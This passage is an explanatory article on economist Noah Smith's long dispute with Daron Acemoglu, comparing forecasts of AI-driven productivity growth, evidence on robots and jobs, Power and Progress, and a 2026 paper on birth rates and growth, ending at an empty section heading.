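# Noah Smith on Daron Acemoglu and economists' forecasts of AI-driven growth

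## The competing forecasts, 2023 to 2025

Noah Smith is an American economist who writes Noahpinion, a newsletter on economics and current affairs. He taught finance at Stony Brook University and wrote a column for Bloomberg before writing the newsletter full time. He has disputed Daron Acemoglu's work on automation for years, and he doubts that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon bring growth of 20% a year.

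Acemoglu is a professor of economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for research on how institutions shape prosperity. He has also written about automation for many years, most broadly in *Power and Progress* (2023), a book he wrote with Johnson.

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. Goldman Sachs had already forecast a gain of roughly 15% for the United States, and a few researchers thought AI might one day make the world economy grow by 30% or more every year. The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they use different measures.

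Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A removal firm that buys a second van may move more furniture per worker with no gain in TFP, because it also uses more capital. If its drivers find a shorter route, both measures go up. A technology that raises TFP usually leads firms to invest more, so labour productivity and gross domestic product (GDP) tend to rise by more than TFP.

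### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu uses a task-based model, which treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. AI can enter the model in four ways: by taking over tasks from people, by helping people do tasks faster, by improving machines that already do tasks, and by creating new tasks. Acemoglu's estimate covers only the first two.

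He gets from single tasks to the whole economy using a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Under the theorem, a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises TFP by the percentage saved times that part's share of GDP. If some activity makes up 5% of GDP and its costs fall by 10%, TFP rises by 0.5%. The theorem applies to competitive markets, where prices reflect what each task is worth and people and machines already work where they are most valuable. There, the knock-on effects of a small improvement, such as workers moving to other tasks, are too slight to matter. The result is an approximation that gets worse as the change gets bigger.

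Acemoglu therefore needed to estimate the share of GDP that AI will affect within ten years and the average cost saving in that share. For the share, he began with work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 tasks in a US database of occupations. He dropped every task in which AI could do half of the activities or fewer, weighted the rest by wages, and arrived at 20% of the economy. But firms will not automate a task just because they can. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had found that automation would be profitable in 23% of the tasks that computer vision could do. For want of any other figure, Acemoglu applied theirs to all of AI, though he conceded that this was "not an innocuous step". Multiplying 20% by 23% gave him an affected share of 4.6% of GDP.

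The savings come from two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave office workers short writing jobs, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer service staff who received an AI assistant and resolved queries about 14% faster. The average is 27%. That is a saving on labour, and labour accounts for 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, which leaves an overall saving of 14.4%. Multiplying the two numbers gives the result:

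4.6% of GDP × 14.4% saving = 0.66% higher TFP after ten years

In a third experiment, programmers with an AI tool finished a set task 55.8% faster. Acemoglu left it out because the task was narrow and the tool had ample training on it. Had he included it, his estimated gain would have been 0.89%.

He then argued that 0.66% is probably too high, because all of these experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task, such as his example of boiling an egg, success is plain to see and a simple rule connects the action to the outcome. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because the answer depends on context, nobody has a large set of confirmed right answers, and an AI that learns from doctors will tend to perform like the average doctor. Acemoglu and his research assistant classed about 73% of the exposed tasks as easy. For the hard ones he assumed a labour saving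 of 7%, half of what the customer service study had found. This lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53%. Acemoglu makes clear that the 7% is a guess, since hardly anyone had yet automated tasks of this kind.

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms add capital. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income. That share is 43% in US business, so the multiplier is about 1.75, and GDP is between 0.93% and 1.16% higher after ten years. With an investment boom like those that followed earlier automation, the range is 1.4% to 1.56%. Acemoglu does not count the extra investment as a gain in welfare, because people pay for it by consuming less.

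Many summaries give Acemoglu's headline number as 0.71%, which comes from the spring 2024 draft. The draft also gave 0.55% for the version with hard tasks. The headline number probably changed because the labour share did. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, took a labour share of 57% from the draft, whereas the published paper has 53.5%. Using 57% in the formula gives 0.71%.

### Goldman Sachs's larger number

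Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published Goldman Sachs's forecast, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, in March 2023. They started from the same US database of occupations. They judged 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity open to automation by AI and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to difficulty level 4 on a seven-point scale. They ruled out jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of current work in the United States and 18% worldwide.

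In their account, the economic gain has two parts. Most workers keep their jobs and use at least some of the freed time productively. Others lose their jobs and find new ones, where their work adds to total output. Together these effects would lift US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years and eventually raise global GDP by 7%.

The 7% is a one-time rise in the level of world output, spread over however many years it takes. The 1.5 points are an annual rate for the US alone, over ten years that begin only once businesses have widely adopted the technology. Acemoglu holds the number of workers fixed, so his GDP gain is the closest counterpart to the US figure, which does not measure TFP. Over ten years, the US figure adds up to about 15%, roughly thirteen times Acemoglu's 1.16%.

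The two forecasts are closer over the decade Acemoglu considers. In Goldman Sachs' *AI May Start to Boost US GDP in 2027*, Briggs and his colleague Devesh Kodnani expected AI to add 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034. Acemoglu's GDP estimate works out to a little over 0.1 points a year.

Goldman's economists later replied to Acemoglu. They attributed more than 80% of the difference to how much work AI will automate (25% of tasks against his 4.6%) and whether to count workers moving into other work and the creation of new tasks. They had some sympathy with his view that many tasks will not be worth automating within ten years, and accepted that the gains may arrive later than people commonly expect. But they expected costs to fall quickly and regarded new kinds of work as a main source of past growth.

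A rough test of how much each point matters is to replace Acemoglu's 4.6% with Goldman's 25% and keep his other assumptions. TFP then rises by 3.6% and GDP by about 6.3%, which is much more than Acemoglu's estimate but less than half of 15%. The rest has to come mostly from what displaced workers go on to do.

Acemoglu and Goldman give similar estimates of how much AI could automate in principle. Acemoglu thinks it could take on 20% of the economy's tasks, and Goldman says a quarter. Their dispute over the amount of automation is largely about how fast AI gets cheap. Acemoglu counts only the 23% of the tasks in his estimate that would be profitable to automate within a decade, whereas Goldman describes a world in which adoption is complete.

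Displaced workers stay employed in Acemoglu's model, but it treats the gain from their moving between existing tasks as negligible. This follows from Hulten's theorem when the change is small. Goldman's objection is persuasive if the change is large, or if people move into work that did not exist before. In a 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast, *How Will AI Impact the Labor Market*, Briggs repeated the 15% baseline. He expected AI to displace about 9% of US workers, some 15 million people, over ten years, and new jobs to absorb them eventually. Acemoglu replied in the same programme that no general law of economics makes job creation keep pace with job losses.

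### The same formula with other inputs

Philippe Aghion, who studies innovation and growth, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France accepted Acemoglu's formula and disputed what he put into it. Their result is about ten times his. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
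| Part of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No single input does the work. Three moderately higher numbers and one slightly higher one multiply up to a factor of ten.

Aghion and Bunel's best argument concerns the 23% profitable share. Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast amounts to assuming that AI gets no cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, one estimate of the recent trend in computing, the profitable share reaches about 50% within the decade. If they fall by 50% a year, it reaches about 80%. Acemoglu did try a decline of 10% a year, which raised the share to 30% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%. He thought even that pace was aggressive because computing is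 only part of the cost of putting AI to use.

The 60% is weaker because it comes from a study of the abilities jobs require, not their separate tasks. It is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to a share of GDP. The 40% saving includes the programming experiment that Acemoglu set aside as too narrow. But Aghion and Bunel point out that the customer service staff's gains grew from 14% in the first month to around 25% after three, and Acemoglu's average uses only the 14%. Combining his 20% exposure with their other three inputs gives a TFP gain of about 2.3% over ten years, more than three times his estimate and a third of theirs.

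Aghion and Bunel express the 6.8% as 0.68 percentage points a year, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. They also made an estimate from earlier technologies instead of tasks. Labour productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 points higher during the electrification of the 1920s than before the First World War, and in the United States it was 0.8 points higher during the computer boom of 1996 to 2007 than in the preceding decade. If AI is comparable, it should add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. This assumes that AI is comparable to electricity and computers, which is much of what is in dispute, and in both cases the boost faded once the technology had spread. The Stone Center has since added three scenarios that Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues published in 2026, which range from 0.12 to 2.10 points a year under a similar formula.

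### What the method misses

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, did not dispute the inputs but thought the whole approach misleading. He made this argument in April 2024 in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he helps run. He compared AI to international trade. When a country opens to trade, much of the benefit comes from its least productive firms closing and their workers and customers moving to better ones. Trade also brings in goods that were previously unavailable. Cowen expected AI to have both effects but found neither in the calculation, which has a single good and savings on existing tasks.

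The point about weak firms follows from the model's assumptions. If labour and capital are already in their best uses, moving them from a bad firm to a good one gains nothing, but real economies have plenty of bad firms. Cowen did not estimate how much AI would speed their exit. He did remark in passing that he would have found a gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible if Acemoglu had meant it as a yearly figure. Aghion and Bunel's yearly estimate was almost exactly that.

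Acemoglu agrees that his estimate leaves out gains from new goods and tasks, and that these could be larger than everything he counts. He leaves them out because they are hard to measure, because the industry is focused on automation and making money from personal data, and because good new tasks may require new institutions and regulation. Cowen rejected the claim about the industry and complained that the gains look small only "because it is assumed AI will not be doing new things". The estimate does depend on that claim. Acemoglu himself writes that much bigger gains are available from generative AI if the industry changes direction, so 0.66% is his forecast for the path he thinks companies are on rather than a limit on the technology.

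Acemoglu also expects some new tasks to do harm. He gives an admittedly speculative example based on a study of how much students would pay to have everyone quit social media. In it, manipulative uses of AI could add 2% to measured GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72%. Cowen thought the analogy with social media was far from how people use AI.

Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out faster science. He thinks large advances are unlikely within ten years, and Cowen replied that if they come in years ten to fifteen, the paper would mislead readers even though its wording is defensible. Aghion and Bunel leave out science as well, and for that reason regard their figure as a possible lower bound. Other omissions make Acemoglu's estimate higher. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms that adopt a major technology have to reorganise around it, which may have delayed the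 gains from earlier digital technology for 20 years. Acemoglu left both facts out of his calculation, which is partly why he calls 0.66% an upper bound. It is an upper bound only if new tasks and science contribute little in the period.

Most later forecasts fell between Acemoglu's and Goldman's. Cunningham's draft survey, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), lists 14 estimates of the extra annual growth from AI, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Some are for TFP, others for labour productivity or GDP. The estimates are less independent than their number suggests, and those that agree often share a source. Economists at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank reused Acemoglu's framework, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model reused the 23%. The Bank for International Settlements assumed a boost of 1.5 points, citing Goldman among others.

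### The case for explosive growth

Acemoglu's formula cannot produce growth near 30% a year, whatever the inputs. Even if AI affected every task in the economy at his average cost saving, TFP would rise by a one-time 14.4%. Researchers who take much faster growth seriously start from a different premise, that AI might replace human labour in nearly all work.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set out the case for explosive growth and the objections to it. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%, about ten times the normal pace. Today an economy can turn part of its output into more machines but not into more workers, and extra machines add less and less when the number of people to use them hardly changes. An AI that could stand in for a worker would remove that limit. Output would pay for chips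 to run more AI workers, which would produce more output. Some AI workers would do research, which raises TFP and so makes all the others more productive.

In their simplest model, output is *Y = A·K^β*, where *K* is everything that investment can build, including AI workers, *A* is TFP, and *β* measures how much output grows when *K* does. Research raises *A*, but ideas become harder to find as *A* increases. In the model, growth speeds up without limit if *β* plus a measure of the returns to research is greater than 1. Estimates for the US economy put that measure at about 0.32, so any *β* above 0.68 is enough. The usual starting assumption is a *β* of 1, which means that doubling the number of factories and workers doubles output.

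Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth does not require research. At the hardware prices they used, enough computing power to match a human brain costs around $15,000. If an AI worker cost that much and did the work of an average American, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year with no new technology. Western countries have saved at such rates in the past. The $15,000 figure is doubtful because it depends on a rough estimate of how much computation a brain performs and on software that uses hardware as efficiently as a brain does.

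Another argument is that quickly automating a great many tasks would itself produce a burst of output, even if growth slowed afterwards.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections. Governments might restrict AI, though Erdil and Besiroglu think this would require lasting cooperation between countries with strong reasons to defect. Land and energy are hard to expand quickly. People may prefer some goods and services to come from other people. Another objection is the Baumol effect, in which sectors whose productivity rises slowly take up a growing share of spending and slow the whole economy. A few essential jobs that AI cannot do might therefore keep growth low even after it has taken over the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics seldom say how low. They do not claim to have refuted the objections, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at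 about even by the end of the century. They also warn that they are applying their models far outside the conditions that economists have tested.

Little of this contradicts Acemoglu's estimate, which is for ten years and for AI that saves about a quarter of the labour cost in a twentieth of the economy. He says nobody can completely rule out a far greater transformation, but he sets it aside because he sees no evidence of it so far. The 30% at the top of Cunningham's list comes from a 2025 model that Erdil built with colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. Under the model's default settings, world output is growing at that rate by 2035. Erdil, whom Cunningham quotes, does not personally expect the US economy to average such growth over the next ten years.

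## Smith's case against Acemoglu on automation, 2022 to 2025

Smith set out his disagreement with Acemoglu most fully in *Book review*, a Noahpinion post of about 7,000 words on *Power and Progress*, published in February 2024. Acemoglu had not yet published his estimate of AI's effect on productivity. They disagreed about wages, jobs and whether anyone can choose which machines get invented.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue in the book that technology has no fixed course. Companies can develop machines that replace workers or machines that give workers new and more valuable things to do, and their choice depends on who holds power. Higher productivity therefore does not raise wages by itself, and Acemoglu and Johnson call the belief that it does the "productivity bandwagon". They argue that electrification eventually went well for workers. As the economist Joshua Gans explains in *Are Acemoglu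 and Johnson right about AI?*, they credit it with creating work for engineers, managers and machine operators, and then for the shops and wholesalers that sold the extra output. Strong unions helped to spread the gains after the Second World War. Acemoglu and Johnson expect AI to go badly if a small, rich group in the technology industry sets its direction, and they want unions, governments and the public to push it towards helping workers.

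### Wages and productivity

The book relies mainly on two periods in which machines improved but most people's pay did not rise: the early Industrial Revolution in Britain, and the United States since the 1970s. Smith noticed that, by the authors' own account, productivity also grew slowly in both. Perhaps wages stagnated because there was little growth to share.

For Britain, Smith cited the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that real wages rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker rose by about 16%. By 1860 profits took a much larger share of national income, but this came at the expense of land rents, and labour's share hardly changed. For the United States, Smith argued that average pay had largely kept pace with productivity. He accepted that pay had become more unequal and that automation might be part of the reason. He also pointed to China and Bangladesh,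 where wages rose quickly while factories filled with later versions of the original British textile machines.

These figures are evidence against the idea that productivity soared and employers kept the gains. They are weaker evidence against another claim in the book, that automation itself held productivity back because many of the new machines were barely better than the people they replaced. If so, wages and productivity would both have grown slowly, as Smith observed. Smith saw this argument and wondered why Acemoglu and Johnson had not built the book around it instead of warning readers against faith in productivity.

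He also thought they handled history carelessly. Their list of inventions that "brought nothing like shared prosperity" includes Fritz Haber's work on artificial fertiliser, because Haber and others later used the same ideas to make chemical weapons. Smith replied that nitrogen fertiliser feeds about half of humanity. He also objected to their praise of Henry Ford for a more cooperative relationship with his workforce, saying that Ford had hired thugs to shoot union organisers. The lack of footnotes made other claims hard to check.

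Smith's opinion of the book got worse with time. In a 2026 podcast, Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he called it "fractally bad", meaning that the thesis was wrong, the chapters supporting it were mostly wrong, and so were the facts supporting the chapters. He again used Haber and Ford as examples. His criticisms are fair to the book as history, but they have little bearing on whether AI will replace workers.

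### Choosing what to invent

Acemoglu and Johnson write as though companies choose among possible technologies. Smith found no case in their book of a union or government pushing a company to develop a different technology to benefit workers. The closest example was American unions in the 1960s, which insisted on training so that their members could run new machines. The training helped workers adapt to inventions that already existed.

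Gans read the book more kindly on this point. He took from it that companies in countries where workers had more power made different choices about automation and still competed successfully abroad. If that is right, firms have some freedom over what they adopt. But Smith wanted evidence that someone has steered invention, and this comparison does not provide it.

Steering a technology also requires knowing where it will lead. In *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea* (Noahpinion, June 2023), Smith asked readers to imagine living in 1870 and knowing that cars, electricity, telephones and mass production were coming. They could have named people who would lose work, such as those who looked after horses, but could not have predicted how many jobs car factories and power stations would create. A model like Acemoglu's would not have helped, because its answer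 depends on numbers that nobody can measure before the technology exists. Experiments showing that AI makes workers faster do not help much either, because an employer might respond by hiring more workers or fewer.

Smith's example of a failed prediction was radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. But in 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Acemoglu and Johnson discuss the same case but conclude that AI often works best alongside a specialist.

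Acemoglu and Johnson offer a test for telling technologies apart. Automation reduces the share of a firm's value added that goes to labour, so governments could subsidise technologies that raise that share. Smith objected that nobody knows a technology's effect until it is in use. This is a strong argument against subsidising the development of unproven technologies, but a weaker one against subsidising their use, which Acemoglu and Johnson also propose, because a government could wait for evidence. Even then, Smith doubts that economists could isolate the effect of a single technology.

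### The evidence on robots

Smith thought economists were as likely as engineers to guess wrong, and he gave Acemoglu's work on industrial robots as an example. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) that had more of the industries installing robots with zones that had fewer. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

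The study covered 722 zones between 1990 and 2007. According to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, each robot replaced about 6.6 jobs in its own zone but 3.3 nationwide, because cheaper goods helped other industries and regions. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the national loss was modest.

Smith had collected the opposing evidence in September 2022, in Noahpinion's *American workers need lots and lots of robots*. He listed six studies:

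- Mann and Püttmann used patents to track automation in the United States and found that it raised employment in local labour markets, though not everywhere.
- Dixon, Hong and Wu found that Canadian companies that adopted more robots hired more people.
- Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found the same for manufacturers in Spain.
- Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found gains in Japan over 40 years.
- Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more staff, although existing nurses worked shorter hours and earned less.
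- Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri found that Finnish firms hired more people after a subsidy helped them buy advanced technology.

Smith concluded that "essentially everyone" was finding the opposite of what Acemoglu and Restrepo found. But several of these studies compare companies, while Acemoglu and Restrepo compared places. The 2024 review blurs the difference by describing their result as a finding that companies with more robots employ fewer people.

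Acemoglu has himself found that companies with robots hire more. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015, of which 598 bought robots. Hours worked grew about 10.9% more at the buyers than at similar firms, while the buyers' competitors shrank. A firm that automates cuts its costs and can take customers from its rivals, which then need fewer workers. When the three economists added up both effects, giving large firms more weight, hiring by robot buyers raised industry employment by 0.7% and losses at competitors lowered it by 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%.

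The French total does not count jobs that cheaper manufactured goods might create in other industries. Growing firms may also be more likely to buy robots, which would exaggerate the gains from adopting them. Still, the study explains how firms with robots can expand while their industry loses jobs. The Spanish study on Smith's list also found job losses at competitors.

This objection does not apply to some of the other evidence for Smith's view. Mann and Püttmann looked at local labour markets, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had. Larry Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, noticed that in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, investment in information technology as a whole had either no effect on jobs and wages or a positive one. This matters because *Power and Progress* blames digital technology in general for the end of shared prosperity, and a finding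 about robots in car plants cannot support so broad a claim.

Later reviews of the research favour neither side completely. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies and found hardly any effect overall, but harm in some settings, including the United States and manufacturing. *Robots and wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) examined 2,468 estimates and found an average effect on wages close to zero. It also found signs that researchers studying the United States favour negative results, so the American evidence may make the effect on wages look worse than it is. Smith was right that Acemoglu and Restrepo's result does not hold everywhere, but he went too far in saying that nearly everyone finds the reverse.

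### Smith's alternative and Farrell's reply

Smith would rather raise workers' share of income after new technology is in use. In the Noahpinion review he suggested giving workers a say in running companies, bargaining over pay across whole industries, and subsidising wages with taxes on capital income. In the June 2023 post he added cash benefits for nearly everyone, which a government could increase quickly if AI began to destroy jobs, and a profits tax that would rise automatically if labour's share of income fell too low. These policies do not require officials to predict what an invention will do. Smith does not expect stronger unions to block automation. Dockworkers in Rotterdam came to accept an automated port once they were assured they would still have work.

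A wage subsidy would also influence what companies invent, which Smith counts in its favour. If the government pays part of the wage bill, a machine that makes people worth hiring becomes more attractive than one that replaces them. Smith too would therefore encourage companies to help workers, but with a general incentive that does not depend on judging each technology. Acemoglu and Johnson also want stronger unions and labour laws, so the two sides are closer on policy than the tone of the review suggests.

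The political scientist Henry Farrell replied in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024). He left the dispute over automation and jobs to the economists, agreed with Smith about Ford, and focused on power. Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, including through persuasion. Smith had called this circular, because anyone who gets what they want must then have had power. Farrell answered that money, contacts and status give some people a consistently better chance of persuading others. A new technology can make those people even richer and more influential, which gives them more say over the next one.

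If Farrell is right, Smith's plan to redistribute later may fail because the winners will be able to stop it. As evidence that money can buy influence, Farrell cited a study of judges who had attended seminars on free-market economics that right-wing foundations paid for. Their rulings changed for years afterwards, as did those of judges who worked with them.

Smith did not see the reply for two years. He answered in 2026, in *The poverty of anti-tech thought*, that persuading people is different from having power over them, and that Americans embraced the big technology companies because they liked the products. He accepted that the rich might buy influence, use it to get richer and then buy more, but he put off the question of whether they could, which is the part of Farrell's argument that most threatens Smith's own proposals.

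### Losing jobs without gaining productivity

By July 2025 Acemoglu had published his forecast of a 0.66% rise in TFP. In *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy*, Smith (2025) called him the leading pessimist about AI among economists. Smith remarked that Acemoglu expects AI to destroy jobs and greatly increase inequality, yet does not expect the automation to raise productivity much.

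The combination looks odd to anyone who assumes that replacing workers saves a lot of money, as Smith did in his 2022 post on robots. Productivity had boomed when farming mechanised, he wrote, and it should have been booming again if machines were taking over large numbers of jobs, but it was not.

Acemoglu's explanation is what he calls so-so automation, which replaces workers but barely lowers costs. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that such technologies threaten employment and wages more than brilliant ones do. Acemoglu's example in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* is the supermarket self-checkout. The shop pays fewer cashiers because customers do the scanning unpaid, but the scanning is no more efficient than before.

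Suppose a firm replaces a worker paid $20 for a task with a machine that does it for $19. The worker loses $20 of work, but the productivity gain is only the $1 the firm saves, or 5%. Whether the firm uses that $1 to cut prices or keeps it as profit, it creates little demand for workers elsewhere. If the machine cost $5, the worker would lose the same $20 of work, but the firm would save $15, and spending that could support a good deal of new employment. The size of the saving therefore doesn't show how much work people lose. If firms automated tasks worth 5% of GDP at a 5% saving, TFP would rise by just 0.25% under Hulten's theorem.

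In a survey of research on automation, Restrepo calls the loss of work the displacement effect and the benefit of lower costs the productivity effect. Whether workers as a group end up better off depends on which effect is larger and on whether new tasks appear.

So Acemoglu can expect both job losses and slow productivity growth without contradicting himself. Large job losses are harder to reconcile with slow growth, because firms would have to automate a great many tasks for savings of about 5%. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate does not assume that they will, and it holds the number of workers fixed, so its low productivity figure is not evidence that job losses will be large.

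Gans doubts that so-so automation will be common with AI, because firms usually have to reorganise to use AI well and he expects them to do so only when the gain is substantial. Acemoglu and Johnson think firms are less careful. They describe firms rushing to replace skilled customer service staff and financial advisers with algorithms that lack these workers' knowledge of particular situations. If the price of the machine later falls from $19 to $10, automation that began as so-so becomes much more productive, although the worker has already been replaced.

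On the Empiricrafting podcast, Smith attacked the productivity forecast itself. He complained that Acemoglu had left out better machines and new tasks, the parts of his own model that might have raised productivity, and had given flimsy reasons for doing so. But Smith wrongly summarized the paper as a forecast that AI will take all the jobs.

In the July 2025 post, Smith wrote that AI had not yet detectably harmed the American job market, and that each alarm so far had turned out to be false, probably including the story that AI was taking jobs from new graduates. A 2022 study by Acemoglu and colleagues, which Smith had cited in his 2024 review, similarly found no discernible link between exposure to AI and the growth of jobs or wages across occupations and industries. Smith did not answer Acemoglu's pessimism with an optimistic forecast, however. He wrote "We don't know" and allowed that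 AI might soon start to destroy jobs in large numbers.

The review had also noted that American wages rose and inequality stopped growing in the decade after 2012, while AI was advancing. Few businesses used AI for most of that time, so those trends are weak evidence about its effects. Smith's uncertainty in 2025 was easier to defend than his 2022 conclusion, based on the robot studies, that automation ultimately benefits workers as a whole.

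## The dispute over Acemoglu's consistency, 2026

On 17 August 2026 The Economist published an article about Acemoglu titled "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". He had just published a new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* The article suggested that economists admire him less in private than in public. It quoted an unnamed economist who accused him of using his models to support populist policies that had already failed. Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) noted that Smith was the only such doubter the magazine named.

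According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*, the magazine's main charges were against Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity, the historical data behind his prize-winning work on institutions, and the treatment of the cotton gin in *Power and Progress*.

In a Noahpinion post the same week, Smith replied that The Economist had not interviewed him but had taken his remark ("I've been yelling about Acemoglu for literally a decade") from a tweet in June. He thought most of the criticisms were justified but denied that they discredited Acemoglu. He argued that nearly every top economist has published questionable assumptions and shaky results, so the fault lies with economics as a field. He still welcomed the article because he thinks economists defer too much to famous colleagues.

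Smith also said he had been "highly critical" of a recent Acemoglu paper on AI and productivity. He did not give its title, but he probably meant the 2024 paper. Acemoglu wrote that paper alone, and a footnote in Smith's post credits co-authors for four other works he discusses but names none for the paper he criticized. Smith also attacked the 2024 paper on the Empiricrafting podcast for what it left out.

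Most of the post is about a newer paper on falling birth rates, which Smith believes contradicts what Acemoglu says about AI.

### The birth-rate paper

Many economists expect ageing and shrinking populations to slow growth. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, found that countries with lower birth rates later had faster growth in GDP per person of working age. (David Autor is a labour economist at MIT. The other two authors are Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott.)

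Their explanation is that young workers become scarce about 20 years after births fall. Young people do much of the work that machines can take over, so firms have a stronger reason to invent and buy machines. In their model, the percentage change in GDP for each 1% change in the number of young workers is

*s* × (1 − *a*/*b*)

where *s* is young workers' share of income, *a* measures how far better technology reduces the value of an extra young worker, and *b* measures how quickly the benefits of further technology run out. If technology did not respond at all, losing 1% of young workers would lower GDP by *s* per cent. If *a* is larger than *b*, the expression is negative and a shortage of young workers raises GDP. This can happen only with technology that replaces workers. Scarcity discourages the kind that makes workers more valuable.

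The paper compares birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 with growth between 1970 and 2020. It also compares 722 US commuting zones, using weekly wages adjusted for workers' age, sex, race and education. The table gives the estimated gain when the birth rate is lower by one birth per 100 people. That is a large difference, given that the world average fell from 3.78 to 1.71 between 1950 and 2025. Gains are in log points, which are close to percentages at this size, with standard errors in brackets. Chance could easily produce an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error.

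| Comparison | Basic estimate | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per working-age adult, countries, 1970–2020 | 23 (11) | 4 (12) |
| The same, as two 25-year periods | 22 (5) | 11 (6) |
| Wages, US commuting zones, 1960–2020 | 15 (4) | 7 (2) |
| The same, as two 30-year periods | 11 (2) | 8 (1) |

Total GDP hardly changed with the birth rate, so higher output per person seems to have made up for the smaller number of workers. Countries with lower birth rates also had more labour-saving patents, and high-technology goods made up a larger share of their exports. Their TFP was about 15 log points higher after 30 years. A similar test across American industries gave a result in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

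### Smith's objections to the evidence

Smith was not persuaded by the country results because they weaken as more controls are added. With education, urbanisation and world region included, the 50-year estimate falls from 23 to 4, well within its margin of error. He argued that if measurable differences explain most of the effect, unmeasurable ones may explain the rest. He was surprised that the paper did not consider institutions, which Acemoglu has long treated as the main cause of prosperity. Acemoglu and his co-authors accept that the 50-year comparison cannot isolate the effect of births with all the controls included. Half the effect survives when they split the data into two periods, but Smith considered that result borderline, and the numbers support his view.

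He found the American results stronger but doubted the explanation. Cities such as Boston and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and fast wage growth after 1970. Smith suggested that talented people moved there from places like Gary, Indiana, and that software and biotechnology companies followed them. Wages in Boston would then have grown faster than Gary's even if birth rates had no effect. Adjusting wages for education does not solve this, because two graduates may differ greatly in skill. A company that patents a robot in Boston can also install it in Gary.

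Smith does not discuss one test in the paper that partly counters his suspicion. It compares each commuting zone's growth in 1960–1990 with its own growth in 1990–2020, which removes any permanent advantage that Boston has over Gary. The estimate is still 9 log points, with a standard error of 2. But the test cannot remove an advantage that grew over time, and Smith says talent began moving in the 1970s. Another result strengthens his suspicion. When every zone counts equally regardless of population, the 60-year estimate drops from 15 to 5, because the relationship is stronger in large cities.

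The paper also has evidence from the Second World War that does not depend on American cities. Countries that lost more soldiers, who were mostly young, later had higher GDP per worker, while higher total war deaths went with lower GDP per worker. This is at best suggestive evidence that a shortage of young people in particular encourages new technology, since the death counts are uncertain and the war affected countries in many other ways.

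Smith listed several studies that found ageing or slow population growth to be harmful. Acemoglu and his co-authors had already argued that two of them depend on the choice of sample and controls. Smith also quoted the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who warned against applying the results to today's birth rates. After a century, a population keeps about 40% of its size at 1.56 children per woman but about 3.5% at 0.75, and no country in the data had experienced anything similar to the latter. Acemoglu readily agreed when Tyler Cowen raised the same point in an interview.

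### The alleged contradiction

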